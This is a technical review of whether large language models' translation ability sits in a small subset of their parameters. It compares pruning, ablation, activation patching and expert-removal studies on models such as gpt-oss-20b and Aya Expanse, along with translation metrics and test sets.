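# Whether translation ability is localised in a small subset of a large language model's parameters

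## What it would mean for translation to be localised

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Most such models had no special training for translation, yet the best of them now translate better than smaller systems built only for that task. They have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they use the same set of parameters to write code, recall facts and do arithmetic. It is unclear how much of that set translation needs. The answer matters in practice because a small part that could translate on its own could run on a phone.

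The phrase "narrow backbone" comes from a figure caption in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026). Martin, Bandarkar and Peng reason that much of a general-purpose model should be unnecessary for translation, because the model also holds factual knowledge, tool use and mathematics, while translation mostly requires understanding a text and writing fluently in another language. They tested this on models that consist largely of interchangeable blocks called experts. They removed half of the experts with almost no loss of translation quality, and interpreted the result as evidence of an "isolated task-level subnetwork for translation". The general hypothesis is that a small subset of parameters carries the ability to translate and that the rest can be removed with little loss of translation quality.

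In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) also describe translation as "mechanistically localized", but in a different sense. They found that about 1% of a model's attention heads, which are far smaller components than experts, have a large effect on translation when the rest of the model is intact. They do not suggest that the other 99% could be removed.

On a rival view, little in the model is specific to translation. A model that can read English and write French may translate by doing one and then the other, with a shared representation of meaning in between, which *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) calls an interlingua. The two views are not strict opposites, because the parameters used for reading and writing could themselves be few. Finding a small subset that translation depends on would therefore not show whether that subset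 is specific to translation or shared with reading and writing.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that Martin and colleagues pruned, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists its dimensions. Suppose its prompt is "Translate into French: The cat sleeps."

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 201,088. It turns each token into a vector of 2,880 numbers. These vectors then pass through 24 layers, and each layer adds to them in two steps.

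The first step is attention. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current vector. When the model is about to write "chat", a head can put most of its weight on "cat". Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads in parallel. The second step is the MLP layer, a feed-forward block that processes each token separately, so it can use information from other tokens only after the heads have copied it to that position.

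After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, say "Le", appends it to the text, and runs again to produce "chat" and then "dort". The same stack of layers produces both French words and Python code, with no separate translation stage. The dispute is over which parts of the stack are necessary for translation.

In a dense model, each layer has one MLP block and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts model splits the block into many experts and runs only a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-20b every layer has 32 experts. A small network, the router, scores all 32 for the current token, keeps the top four and gives them weights w that sum to 1. For an incoming vector h, the output of the layer is

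w₁E₁(h) + w₂E₂(h) + w₃E₃(h) + w₄E₄(h),

where E₁ to E₄ are the four chosen experts. The model therefore has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for any one token. This kind of sparsity is no evidence of localisation. Different tokens go to different experts, and a whole paragraph may touch most of them.

The mixture-of-experts design does make localisation easier to test. An expert is a separate unit that one can remove along with its entry in the router, whereas a dense MLP block is not divided into such units. Averaging the weight that the router gives an expert over a body of text yields the expert's routing mass, which Martin and colleagues used to choose which experts to delete. Routing mass measures how much the model uses an expert, which need not match how much worse the output would be without it.

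The components differ enormously in size. Dividing OpenAI's totals by the number of units gives these rough figures for gpt-oss-20b:

| Unit | Number in the model | Parameters in each | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1,536 | 0.4 million | 0.002% |
| Expert | 768 | 25 million | 0.12% |
| Layer | 24 | 820 million | 3.9% |

So "a small subset" can refer to very different numbers of parameters. One per cent of the heads in this model would be about 15 heads, or 0.03% of its parameters. Half of the experts contain more than nine billion parameters, and deleting them still leaves a model of 11.4 billion. That model would not be much faster per token, because each layer would still run four experts.

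### Sufficient, necessary, exclusive

The word "localised" also conflates three claims about what a subset does. Here M stands for the whole model, S for some subset of its parameters, and T for the translation score.

- S is *sufficient* if the model still translates when everything else is gone: T(S) is close to T(M).
- S is *necessary* if removing it destroys translation: T(M without S) collapses.
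- S is *exclusive* if translation needs it and other tasks do not: T(M without S) collapses while scores on other tasks stay about where they were.

Sufficiency and necessity are easy to satisfy. The whole model is sufficient for translation, so sufficiency is interesting only when the subset S is small. The table that turns tokens into vectors is necessary for translation, but also for everything else the model does.

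A small subset of a model's parameters can be both sufficient and necessary for translation without being exclusive to it. In a toy model with ten equal-sized blocks, block 1 turns English text into a representation of its meaning, block 2 writes French from such a representation, and the other eight hold chess openings, Python, chemistry and so on. The model can still translate English into French without those eight, so blocks 1 and 2 are sufficient, though they make up only a fifth of the model. Deleting either one stops translation, so both are also necessary. But neither is exclusive to translation, because the model also uses block 1 to answer an English question about chess and block 2 to write a French poem.

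Suppose instead that blocks 1 and 2 were used only for translation. Deleting the other eight blocks would give the same result, so an experimenter who measured only translation could not tell the two models apart.

Redundancy also separates sufficiency from necessity. If the model had an eleventh block that duplicated block 2, blocks 1 and 2 would still be sufficient, but block 2 would no longer be necessary, because the duplicate could do the writing. Block 2 and its duplicate would be necessary only as a pair, meaning that translation would fail if both were removed.

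The narrow backbone claim is primarily that the retained experts are sufficient for translation. "Isolated" suggests the much stronger claim that they serve only translation. That fits poorly with Martin and colleagues' own account of what survives pruning. They list instruction following, output formatting and stable text generation among the abilities the retained experts appear to preserve, and almost any other task would need those too.

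### What each tool can test

**Pruning** permanently removes weights, heads, experts or layers. The experimenter runs the model on sample text, called calibration text, ranks the components by some measure of importance, deletes the lowest-ranked and checks whether the remaining model still translates. This directly tests whether the remaining components are sufficient, at least for the languages and kinds of text evaluated. It does not show that they are the smallest sufficient subset, or that the deleted components played no role before. Many studies add recovery tuning, a short round of training to repair the damage. This weakens the inference, because a good score after retraining shows that the remaining parameters can learn to translate again, perhaps by taking over work the deleted ones did. Pruning can test exclusivity only if someone also tests the smaller model on other tasks, and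 Martin and colleagues evaluated only translation.

**Ablation** tests whether a component is necessary by switching it off, or fixing it at its average output, and measuring what the model then does worse. Almost any damage to a network does some harm, so the result means little unless the experimenter also ablates the same number of randomly chosen components for comparison. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its job. In one case it cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Running the ablated model on other tasks tests whether the component is exclusive to translation.

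**Activation patching** puts a component's output from one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One saves the model's internal outputs on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting a single component's output with the saved version, and watches whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would pick out components that track the language instead. Work on translation typically pairs a clean prompt, which leads the model to the right word y, with a corrupted one that does not. The effect of copying a component from the clean run into the corrupted run is

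Δ = log p(y | corrupted prompt, component patched) − log p(y | corrupted prompt).

Patching in this direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two components must both work, restoring only one doesn't recover the behaviour, but breaking either one disrupts it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but breaking only one does no harm.

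"Sufficient" is a weaker claim in a patching experiment than in pruning, because the rest of the model is still running. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved output already contains the head's work, but the neuron could not produce the answer if the rest of the model were removed. The same caution applies to steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's internal state to induce a behaviour. Lasnier and colleagues built such vectors from about 1% of the heads in each of two groups, got translations from a prompt with no instruction in it, and called the heads sufficient. Their result shows that these heads can switch translation on, but all the MLP layers and the remaining heads were still needed to carry it out.

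No single intervention is enough to show that translation is localised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a reasonable standard for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

**Probing** trains a small classifier to predict some property from a model's internal vectors, such as which language the model is about to write. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that the model may not use it. The classifier may also have memorised its training data. One check is to compare its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on a control task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. Probing alone tests none of the three claims,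 but it is a good way to decide where to intervene.

**Selective training** updates a chosen subset of parameters and freezes the rest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, improved translation about as much by training 64 heads as by training the full model. This shows that changing those heads is enough to improve translation, but not that the ability is located in them, because the frozen parameters still contribute. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, got similar results by training randomly chosen parameters. Across eleven language tasks, none of them translation, a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9 after training on a random 0.1% of its parameters and 70.2 after training on all of them. A chosen subset's success is therefore weak evidence about location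 unless it beats a random subset of the same size. Finding where a model carries a signal also may not show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of stored facts, found that causal tracing added at most 3.2% to the explained variance in how well edits worked, beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

### Scores and test sets

All of these experiments need a measure of how well a model translates. BLEU, the oldest in common use, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap in words and short phrases with a human reference translation. It penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

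Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human judgements. xCOMET, by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), scores a translation from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Two ninths of the score comes from errors that the metric marks in the translation. This part starts at 25 points and loses 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, so a sentence with one major error would get 20/25, or 0.8. The rest of the score comes from direct predictions of quality.

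On MetricX-24 (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* reports 2026 English–German scores of 1.3 for human translators, 3.8 for a dedicated translation model with 3.3 billion parameters and 5.3 for a 600-million-parameter version of that model.

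Learned metrics can miss errors common in damaged models, which tend to stop early or repeat themselves. Juraska and colleagues tested the previous version of MetricX on pairs of translations in which one was the other pasted in twice. It ranked the doubled text as worse only 38% of the time. Training on artificial examples of bad output and a wider set of human ratings raised this to 99% in their main new version.

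As a rough guide, an xCOMET loss of 0.01 is marginal and one of 0.05 is real. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.012 on the largest version of xCOMET, people agreed with the metric about which was better roughly 80% of the time, and a gap of 0.020 raised agreement to 90%. BLEU needed a gap of 2.3 points for 80% agreement and never reached 90%. When BLEU put one system two points ahead of an unrelated one, people agreed only slightly more than half the time, compared with about 90% for successive versions of the same system. BLEU is therefore less risky for comparing a model with its own pruned version than for comparing it with an unrelated system.

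Studies often use two test sets, FLORES-200 and WMT24++. FLORES-200 contains the same sentences in more than 200 languages. Researchers often use its 997 development sentences to find important components and its 1,012 test sentences to score the result. WMT24++ is harder and has 960 English segments from four domains, with human translations covering 55 languages and dialects. In Martin and colleagues' xCOMET results, the unpruned gpt-oss-20b averages 0.942 on FLORES and 0.830 on WMT24++, so a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the intact model's score on the same text.

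Different kinds of damage can also produce the same drop in an average score. Martin and colleagues give a malformed or missing translation a score of zero and report the rate of such failures separately. A drop of 0.09 from a starting score of 0.94 could mean that every translation got somewhat worse, or that one in ten failed outright and the rest were as good as before.

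## Pruning translation-only models and dense language models

Researchers were deleting parameters from translation-only systems years before general-purpose language models could translate well. The translation-only systems usually had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation.

### Early work on translation-only models

See, Luong and Manning (2016), in *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning*, pruned an English–German model with more than 200 million parameters. The model was a recurrent network, a design that predates the transformer and reads a sentence one word at a time. They used the simplest measure of importance, the size of each weight, and set the smallest weights to zero regardless of where they were in the network. Deleting 40% of the weights made little difference to BLEU. Beyond that, quality fell quickly,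 but recovery tuning restored it. With 80% of the weights gone, the tuned model scored 20.91, against 20.48 for the original, and with 90% gone it scored 20.13.

Most of the redundant parameters were in the lower layers and in the tables that turn words into vectors. At 80% pruning, the procedure deleted every parameter belonging to 1,194 uncommon target words. Removing attention weights or the weights that score candidate output words harmed translation much more. See and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same pattern of missing connections. These scored close to the original, so the network did not need the particular values of the surviving weights to translate about as well.

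Transformers tolerated less pruning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sparsity of Neural Machine Translation Models*, could delete about 20% of a transformer's weights without harm, or 50% with further training. They then restored the deleted weights, starting them at zero, and trained the whole model again. Two rounds of this raised BLEU from 27.5 to 28.3, while ordinary extra training reached only 27.7, so the weights that could be deleted without harm could also improve translation when restored and retrained.

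In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be pruned had recognisable, specialised functions. One in the first layer, for example, attended to the rarest words in the sentence. This is good evidence that a few heads matter much more than the rest, but attention heads hold a minority of a transformer's parameters, and the MLP layers were not pruned.

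Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze some components of a 213-million-parameter Turkish–English transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest. The fully trained model scored 24.3 BLEU. Training only the attention weights gave 21.5, only the MLP layers 20.8, and only the word vectors 4.4. Attention and MLP layers can apparently substitute for each other to a large extent, though training attention alone worked clearly better in smaller models. Where a model's translation ability is located therefore depends partly on which components were trained. In language modelling, by contrast, the word vectors mattered most, which is a reason to be cautious about extending any of these findings to general-purpose models.

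### Removing experts from NLLB-200

The closest precedent for the narrow backbone claim is work on NLLB-200, a family of translation models covering 202 languages. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina, 2022) pruned the largest version, a mixture-of-experts model with 54.5 billion parameters. Of these, 51.6 billion are in the model's 1,536 experts, which are spread across 12 layers of 128. In each of these layers, each token is routed to two experts.

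To rank the experts, the team ran the model on sample translations and computed

importance(e) = f(e) × exp(c(e)),

where f(e) is the fraction of tokens for which the router ranks expert e first, and c(e) is the average weight it gives the expert on those tokens. Since c(e) lies between 0 and 1, the exponential can vary only between 1 and about 2.7. The score is mostly a count of how often the router prefers an expert, with a modest bonus for preferring it strongly.

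Koishekenov and colleagues then deleted the lowest-ranked experts without fine-tuning the model afterwards. They could remove half the experts with no loss of quality when they pooled the statistics over all translation directions, and so deleted the same experts for every language. Removing 80% worked only if they chose the experts separately for each direction. They measured quality with chrF++, which scores the overlap in characters and words with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Across 53 languages, the full model averaged 36.8, the direction-specific version 36.6 and the pooled version 35.3.

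Those gaps are small, but so is the benefit of having experts. A dense model with the same architecture and only 3.3 billion parameters scored 35.8. Pooled pruning at 80% left a model that did worse than this dense one, whereas direction-specific pruning kept nearly four fifths of the experts' advantage.

The team did not need a separate set of experts for every direction. They got the same 36.6 by choosing encoder experts according to the source language alone and decoder experts according to the target language alone. The encoder result follows from the design, because NLLB-200's encoder never receives the target language, but the decoder result is an empirical finding. When two directions had the same target language, the decoder experts common to both sets made up 55% to 87% of all the experts in either set, compared with 13% to 39% when the targets differed. The experts had specialised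 by language, which fits a division into reading and writing better than it fits a dedicated skill for each direction, such as Korean to French.

None of this work could have located translation within a general-purpose model. Every parameter in a translation-only model got its value from training on translation, so deleting 80% of them shows that the model had more capacity than translation required. The model had no other abilities to remove, and no other task on which to test whether the remaining parameters were used only for translation. A general-purpose model might have as much spare capacity as NLLB-200, plus everything it stores for other purposes, or it might have little spare capacity because so many tasks share each weight.

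### Removing layers from a general-purpose model

In 2025, teams at WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, tried to shrink Aya Expanse 8B, a general-purpose, dense multilingual model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters (Gaido, Gowda and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression*). Two teams removed layers.

In *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference*, Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025) removed layers one at a time. At each step they measured translation quality with each remaining layer deleted in turn, then dropped the layer whose removal did the least harm. Removing the first or last layer badly damaged translation, while removing some others made little difference. Moslem had found in earlier work on speech translation, *Efficient Speech Translation through Model Compression and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), that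 this iterative method worked much better than removing a fixed block of middle layers. The team produced models with 24, 20 and 16 layers and fine-tuned each on up to 100,000 sentence pairs of news commentary.

Ponce, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Vicomtech@WMT 2025*, merged neighbouring layers instead of deleting them. Merging layers A, B and C gives one layer with weights A + (B − A) + (C − A), or B + C − A, so the result is not strictly a subset of the original parameters. An evolutionary search tried combinations of merges for 10,000 steps, favouring those whose internal outputs stayed closest to the original model's on 96 sentences of calibration text. They then tuned the merged models on three million translation pairs. For the smallest model, they also tried distillation, using the original model to correct the smaller one's own outputs.

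The table gives Czech–German scores after tuning. COMET is an older metric related to xCOMET. Each team chose its own test text for COMET, so each team's scores need a separate baseline.

| Model | Layers | COMET, team's own test | xCOMET, official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, unpruned | 32 | 0.872 (Moslem), 0.848 (Ponce) | 0.553 |
| Moslem and colleagues | 24 | 0.857 | 0.399 |
| | 20 | 0.840 | 0.324 |
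| | 16 | 0.794 | 0.214 |
| Ponce and colleagues, 8-bit | 24 | 0.832 | 0.444 |
| | 16 | 0.795 | 0.337 |
| Ponce and colleagues, distilled | 8 | 0.780 | 0.306 |

On the first team's own test, removing a quarter of the layers kept 98% of the quality. On the official test, the same model lost 0.15 of xCOMET, a severe loss. The two metrics have different scales, so the drops can't be compared directly. But the first team picked its layers on the same 500 sentences it later used for testing, and tuned on text from the same source, so the official scores are the better guide to what the models could still do. They suggest that neither method found 24 of Aya's layers that could translate at close to the original quality. The 16-layer model often failed to stop. In 335 of 2,868 segments, its output was at least twice as long as the source, compared with 83 for the intact model.

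Rounding each weight to four bits, which keeps every parameter, worked far better than deleting layers. It shrank Aya Expanse from 15 to 5.6 gigabytes, and the smaller model scored 0.557, practically the same as the original. Translation quality apparently suffers much less from imprecise weights than from missing layers, so an engineer who only wants a smaller translator has little reason to delete layers first.

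### What recovery tuning hides

Both teams published scores for their pruned models only after tuning, which can be misleading, as English–Egyptian Arabic shows. With half its layers removed, leaving 16, the model of Moslem and colleagues scored 0.821 on their own test, above the intact model's 0.815. This does not show that deleting layers improved translation, because Aya, the original model, was weak in Egyptian Arabic, and the team had tuned the pruned model on 83,200 synthetic examples in the dialect and tested it on others made in the same way. On the independent WMT24++ text, the 24-layer model still beat the original, but the 16-layer model scored well below it. Separating the effect of pruning from that of tuning would require a score for the full model tuned on the same examples, which is missing.

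The distilled 8-layer model of Ponce and colleagues scored 50.3 on chrF, a character-overlap score similar to chrF++, when given only an instruction to translate from Czech to German. When the prompt also contained five example translations, its score fell to 14.5, while the original model's score hardly changed, going from 54.1 to 53.7. Distillation seems to have fitted the small model to one form of request, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pruning had isolated the original model's translation ability.

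*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026), which covers the next edition of the task, provides a direct comparison using versions of Gemma 3 12B, a dense model with 48 layers. Vicomtech, the research centre that developed the merging method, removed half of the channels inside the MLP layers and submitted the model both with and without recovery tuning. The scores are from COMET-Kiwi, which rates translations from 0 to 100 without using a reference translation.

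| Gemma 3 12B | Czech–German | English–Chinese | English–Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 56.3 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Half the MLP channels removed | 26.5 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| The same, after recovery tuning | 44.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 |

Both pruned versions also had their weights rounded to four bits, but another team's entry shows that rounding alone lowers the score by about a point. Tuning recovered 60% of the loss in Czech–German, 12% in English–Chinese and 75% in Egyptian Arabic. The surviving channels were the same in each case. The last row therefore badly overstates how well those channels translated on their own, by a different amount for each language pair.

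COMET-Kiwi can also be unreliable. With only a quarter of its channels removed, the model scored 70.7 for Egyptian Arabic, far above the intact model, but MetricX rated the same output slightly worse than the intact model's. The large drops in the table are more reliable because MetricX also shows them.

Milder layer pruning of Gemma did less damage. After one team dropped four layers and tuned the model, its COMET-Kiwi score stayed within about a point of the original's, though its MetricX error for Czech–German rose from 6.3 to 7.4. Another team removed eight layers and 30% of the MLP neurons, then tuned the model for English–Chinese. That model scored 56.9 on English–Chinese but 10.5 on Czech–German, which the team had not targeted, so it had not kept or relearned a general ability to translate.

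These failures are evidence against the idea that translation occupies a particular set of layers. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that it depends on a small set of weights spread across every layer, because deleting a whole layer also deletes any useful weights in it. See and colleagues could remove so much of their translation model partly because they pruned individual weights.

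### How calibration text shapes what survives

Deleting individual weights from a general-purpose model also has problems. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 3 and Aya 23 models without recovery tuning, and varied the language of the calibration text. They tested abilities that translation needs, but not translation itself.

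Calibrating on the target language always helped the pruned models predict text in that language, sometimes by a lot. With the better of the two pruning methods, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's perplexity on Arabic (lower is better) rose from 13.7 to 19.1 when calibrated on Arabic, and to 39.8 when calibrated on English. The effect on reading comprehension and reasoning was less predictable, as calibrating on the language of the test gave the best result in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23. Factual recall suffered whatever the calibration language. Llama 3's score for answering German questions from memory fell from 27.0 to 10.4 with the best calibration.

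To find out why, Kurz and colleagues split the models' internal vectors into a part that varies with the language and a part that languages share. Matching the calibration language protected the language-specific part, mainly in the early and final layers. Pruning damaged the shared part about equally for every calibration language, and most in the middle layers. If translation relies on a shared representation of meaning, a model pruned on German text could keep writing fluent German while failing to convey what the source sentence meant. This is a guess, because no one has run the same experiment on translation.

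The pruning also changed how often language-specific neurons fired, but the average size of their output stayed about the same. These neurons are units in the MLP layers that fire mainly for one language.

The team pruned Llama 3 three times, using different samples of text in the same language, and compared which weights each run deleted. In the first layer, the runs deleted mostly the same weights among those that determine which tokens the attention heads read and what they copy. The runs overlapped much less in the attention output weights, which write what the heads have gathered back into each token's vector, especially after the 20th layer. A single pruning run is therefore weak evidence that the surviving weights are where an ability resides.

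## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Experts are much smaller than layers, so pruning them can be more selective. Martin and colleagues pruned experts in gpt-oss-20b and, less extensively, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per layer for each token. Their study is the best evidence that a modest part of a general-purpose model is sufficient for translation, but other work on pruning experts gives reasons to doubt that this part is specific to translation.

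### Choosing the experts

The calibration text was the development sentences of FLORES-200. The model translated them between English and one of four core languages: German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. The team recorded the router's weights at every token of the instruction, the source sentence and the translation. An expert's routing mass is its average weight over those N tokens:

m(e) = (w₁(e) + w₂(e) + … + w_N(e)) / N

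Here wᵢ(e) is the weight that the router gives expert e at token i, or zero if it does not pick e for that token. The masses in a layer sum to 1, so the average mass in gpt-oss-20b is 1/32, or about 0.03. An expert that the router picks for half the tokens, with an average weight of 0.3, has a mass of 0.15. An expert that it picks for only 1% of tokens has a mass of at most 0.01, however much it contributes to those tokens.

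Within each layer, the experts with the lowest routing mass go first. The simplest plan would remove the same number from every layer. Martin and colleagues instead kept more experts in the layers where routing differs most between languages, because earlier research on multilingual routing had found language-specific processing mainly in the first and last layers. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the distribution of routing mass in a layer for the target language and q is the distribution for English, the divergence is

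D(p, q) = ½ Σ p(e) log₂(p(e)/r(e)) + ½ Σ q(e) log₂(q(e)/r(e)),

where r is the average of p and q. It is 0 if the two languages use the experts identically and 1 if they have no expert in common. If German used experts 1 and 2 equally and English used experts 2 and 3 equally, it would be 0.5.

The divergences then determine how many experts each layer keeps. Removing an average of k experts per layer from gpt-oss-20b leaves 24 × (32 − k) experts in total. Every layer must keep at least four, because the router picks four per token, and the rest are divided among the layers in proportion to their divergences. At k = 24, for example, the model keeps 192 experts. Keeping four per layer uses 96 of them, and the other 96 average four per layer, so a layer with average divergence keeps eight experts and one with twice the average keeps 12. At k = 28, each layer keeps exactly four experts and runs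 all of them for every token.

This rule assumes that translation depends most on the layers that treat languages differently. It worked somewhat better than cutting every layer equally. This result fits the view of translation as reading and writing at least as well as it fits the idea of a dedicated translation module.

### What remains after pruning

The experts contain about 19.1 billion of gpt-oss-20b's 20.9 billion parameters. The other 1.8 billion, which include the attention heads, the routers and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, remain in every version.

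| Experts removed | Experts left per layer, on average | Parameters | File size | GPU memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 20.9 billion | 39.0 GiB | 41.7 GiB |
| 50% | 16 | 11.4 billion | 21.2 GiB | 23.9 GiB |
| 75% | 8 | 6.6 billion | 12.3 GiB | 15.0 GiB |
| 87.5% | 4 | 4.2 billion | 7.8 GiB | 10.5 GiB |

These sizes assume 16 bits per weight, which overstates the practical saving because OpenAI distributes the model with its expert weights already rounded to about four bits. Martin's team entered four-bit versions of its pruned models in the 2026 WMT compression task. By Gowda and colleagues' measurements, those files shrink by about 0.3 GiB for each expert removed per layer. Extrapolating to no removal gives roughly 13 GiB for the intact model, so rounding alone saves about as much space as deleting three quarters of the experts, though an engineer can do both.

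Expert pruning removes no attention heads, so the "narrow backbone" has fewer experts but the same number of heads. The experiment therefore cannot show whether translation needs all of the heads or only a few.

### Translation quality without retraining

Martin and colleagues compared ways of choosing experts by translating 128 FLORES sentences with each pruned version of gpt-oss-20b and averaging the xCOMET scores over five runs. The table gives the average for the four core languages, into and out of English, with no training after pruning. "First choices" is the ranking that Koishekenov and colleagues devised for NLLB-200, based mostly on how often the router ranks an expert first. REAP is a newer ranking that also depends on the size of an expert's output. Only the first column of scores uses the rule that removes different numbers of experts from different layers.

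| Experts removed | Routing mass, cut varies by layer | Routing mass, equal cut | First choices | REAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .883 | .883 | .883 | .883 | .883 |
| 25% | .881 | .883 | .881 | .872 | .715 |
| 50% | .864 | .845 | .850 | .801 | .377 |
| 62.5% | .818 | .774 | .784 | .626 | .078 |
| 69% | .753 | .706 | .721 | .347 | .013 |
| 75% | .537 | .494 | .521 | .107 | .008 |
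| 81% | .223 | .174 | .292 | .034 | .000 |
| 87.5% | .000 | .001 | .038 | .000 | .000 |

With half of the experts removed, the full method loses 0.019, a small difference but perhaps not quite the "negligible" one that Martin and colleagues describe. Deleting a random quarter of the experts does more damage than selectively deleting 69% of them. The model therefore cannot translate with just any half of its experts, and the routing statistics help identify which ones matter.

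When every layer loses the same number of experts, the older first-choice ranking does slightly better than routing mass from about 44% removal onwards. The full method leads at 50% removal because of its layer rule, which helps mainly with translation into English. At 75% removal, the rule raises the score for translation into English from .479 to .599 but lowers the score for translation out of English from .508 to .475.

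Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, designed REAP to protect rarely used specialists. Its score is

S(e) = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to expert e,

where g(x) is the router's weight and ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. Suppose the router uses expert A on 40% of tokens, with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 1, and uses expert B on 1% of tokens, with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 4. A's routing mass is 0.08 and B's is 0.005, so routing mass would keep A. But their REAP scores are 0.2 and 2, so REAP would keep B. Lasby and colleagues reason that an average over all tokens risks deleting experts that the model seldom needs but needs badly.

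Keeping the frequently used experts worked much better for translation with gpt-oss-20b. Martin and colleagues suggest that experts that make small but frequent contributions may keep the output stable and well formed. They also suspect that the length of an expert's output vector matters less than REAP assumes, because the model rescales its vectors between layers.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B complicate this explanation. With 50% of experts removed, the full method still scored highest, at .844 against .804 for first choices and .801 for REAP. At higher removal rates both alternatives scored better than the full method, although every version had degraded badly. The best set of experts to keep therefore depends on the model and on how many are removed, which weakens the case for a single well-defined backbone. Several quite different subsets may be sufficient.

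For the main test of gpt-oss-20b, the team pruned the model once, using translations from English into all four core languages, and evaluated it on the full FLORES test set and WMT24++. The average covers German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin in both directions. It starts higher because it leaves out the two weakest languages.

| Experts removed | FLORES | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | .942 | .830 |
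| 50% | .930 | .812 |
| 62.5% | .896 | .771 |
| 69% | .859 | .734 |

The loss at 50% is again small on both test sets. Martin and colleagues also call the losses at 70% minor in their abstract, which understates them. At 69%, the model loses .082 on FLORES and .096 on WMT24++, and the average loss for the four core languages in the previous table is .130.

### Transfer between languages, directions and domains

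The transfer results mostly rule out the possibility that pruning kept only what the model needs for the particular sentences and languages in the calibration text. Scores for Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were not used to choose the experts, fell at about the same rate as scores for the core languages. Even pruning for a single language worked fairly well for the others. Models pruned on translations out of English could also translate into English, sometimes better than models pruned for that direction.

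The domain of the text also mattered little. Martin and colleagues tested European Union law for German, the Kyoto Free Translation Task for Japanese, technical text for Bengali, and song lyrics, novels and subtitles for Egyptian Arabic. The scores started at different levels but fell in much the same way as on FLORES. Every translation was into or out of English, so the study does not show that the pruned model could translate directly between other languages, such as from Japanese into German.

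The three unseen languages are also among the best represented on the web. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found much poorer transfer to a smaller language. They used REAP, calibrated on ordinary English text, to remove a quarter of the experts from four recent models. Scores fell by a median of 1.7 points on English reading comprehension and 21.4 points on the same questions in Lithuanian. Translation from English into Lithuanian fell by an average of 22.7 chrF++ points.

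The two studies are compatible, because calibration on translations into four languages exposes the router to far more than English. But a set of experts that works for Spanish and Russian may fail for languages with less training data. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that switching off the experts that only one language used did the most harm to low-resource languages. High-resource languages could apparently fall back on shared experts.

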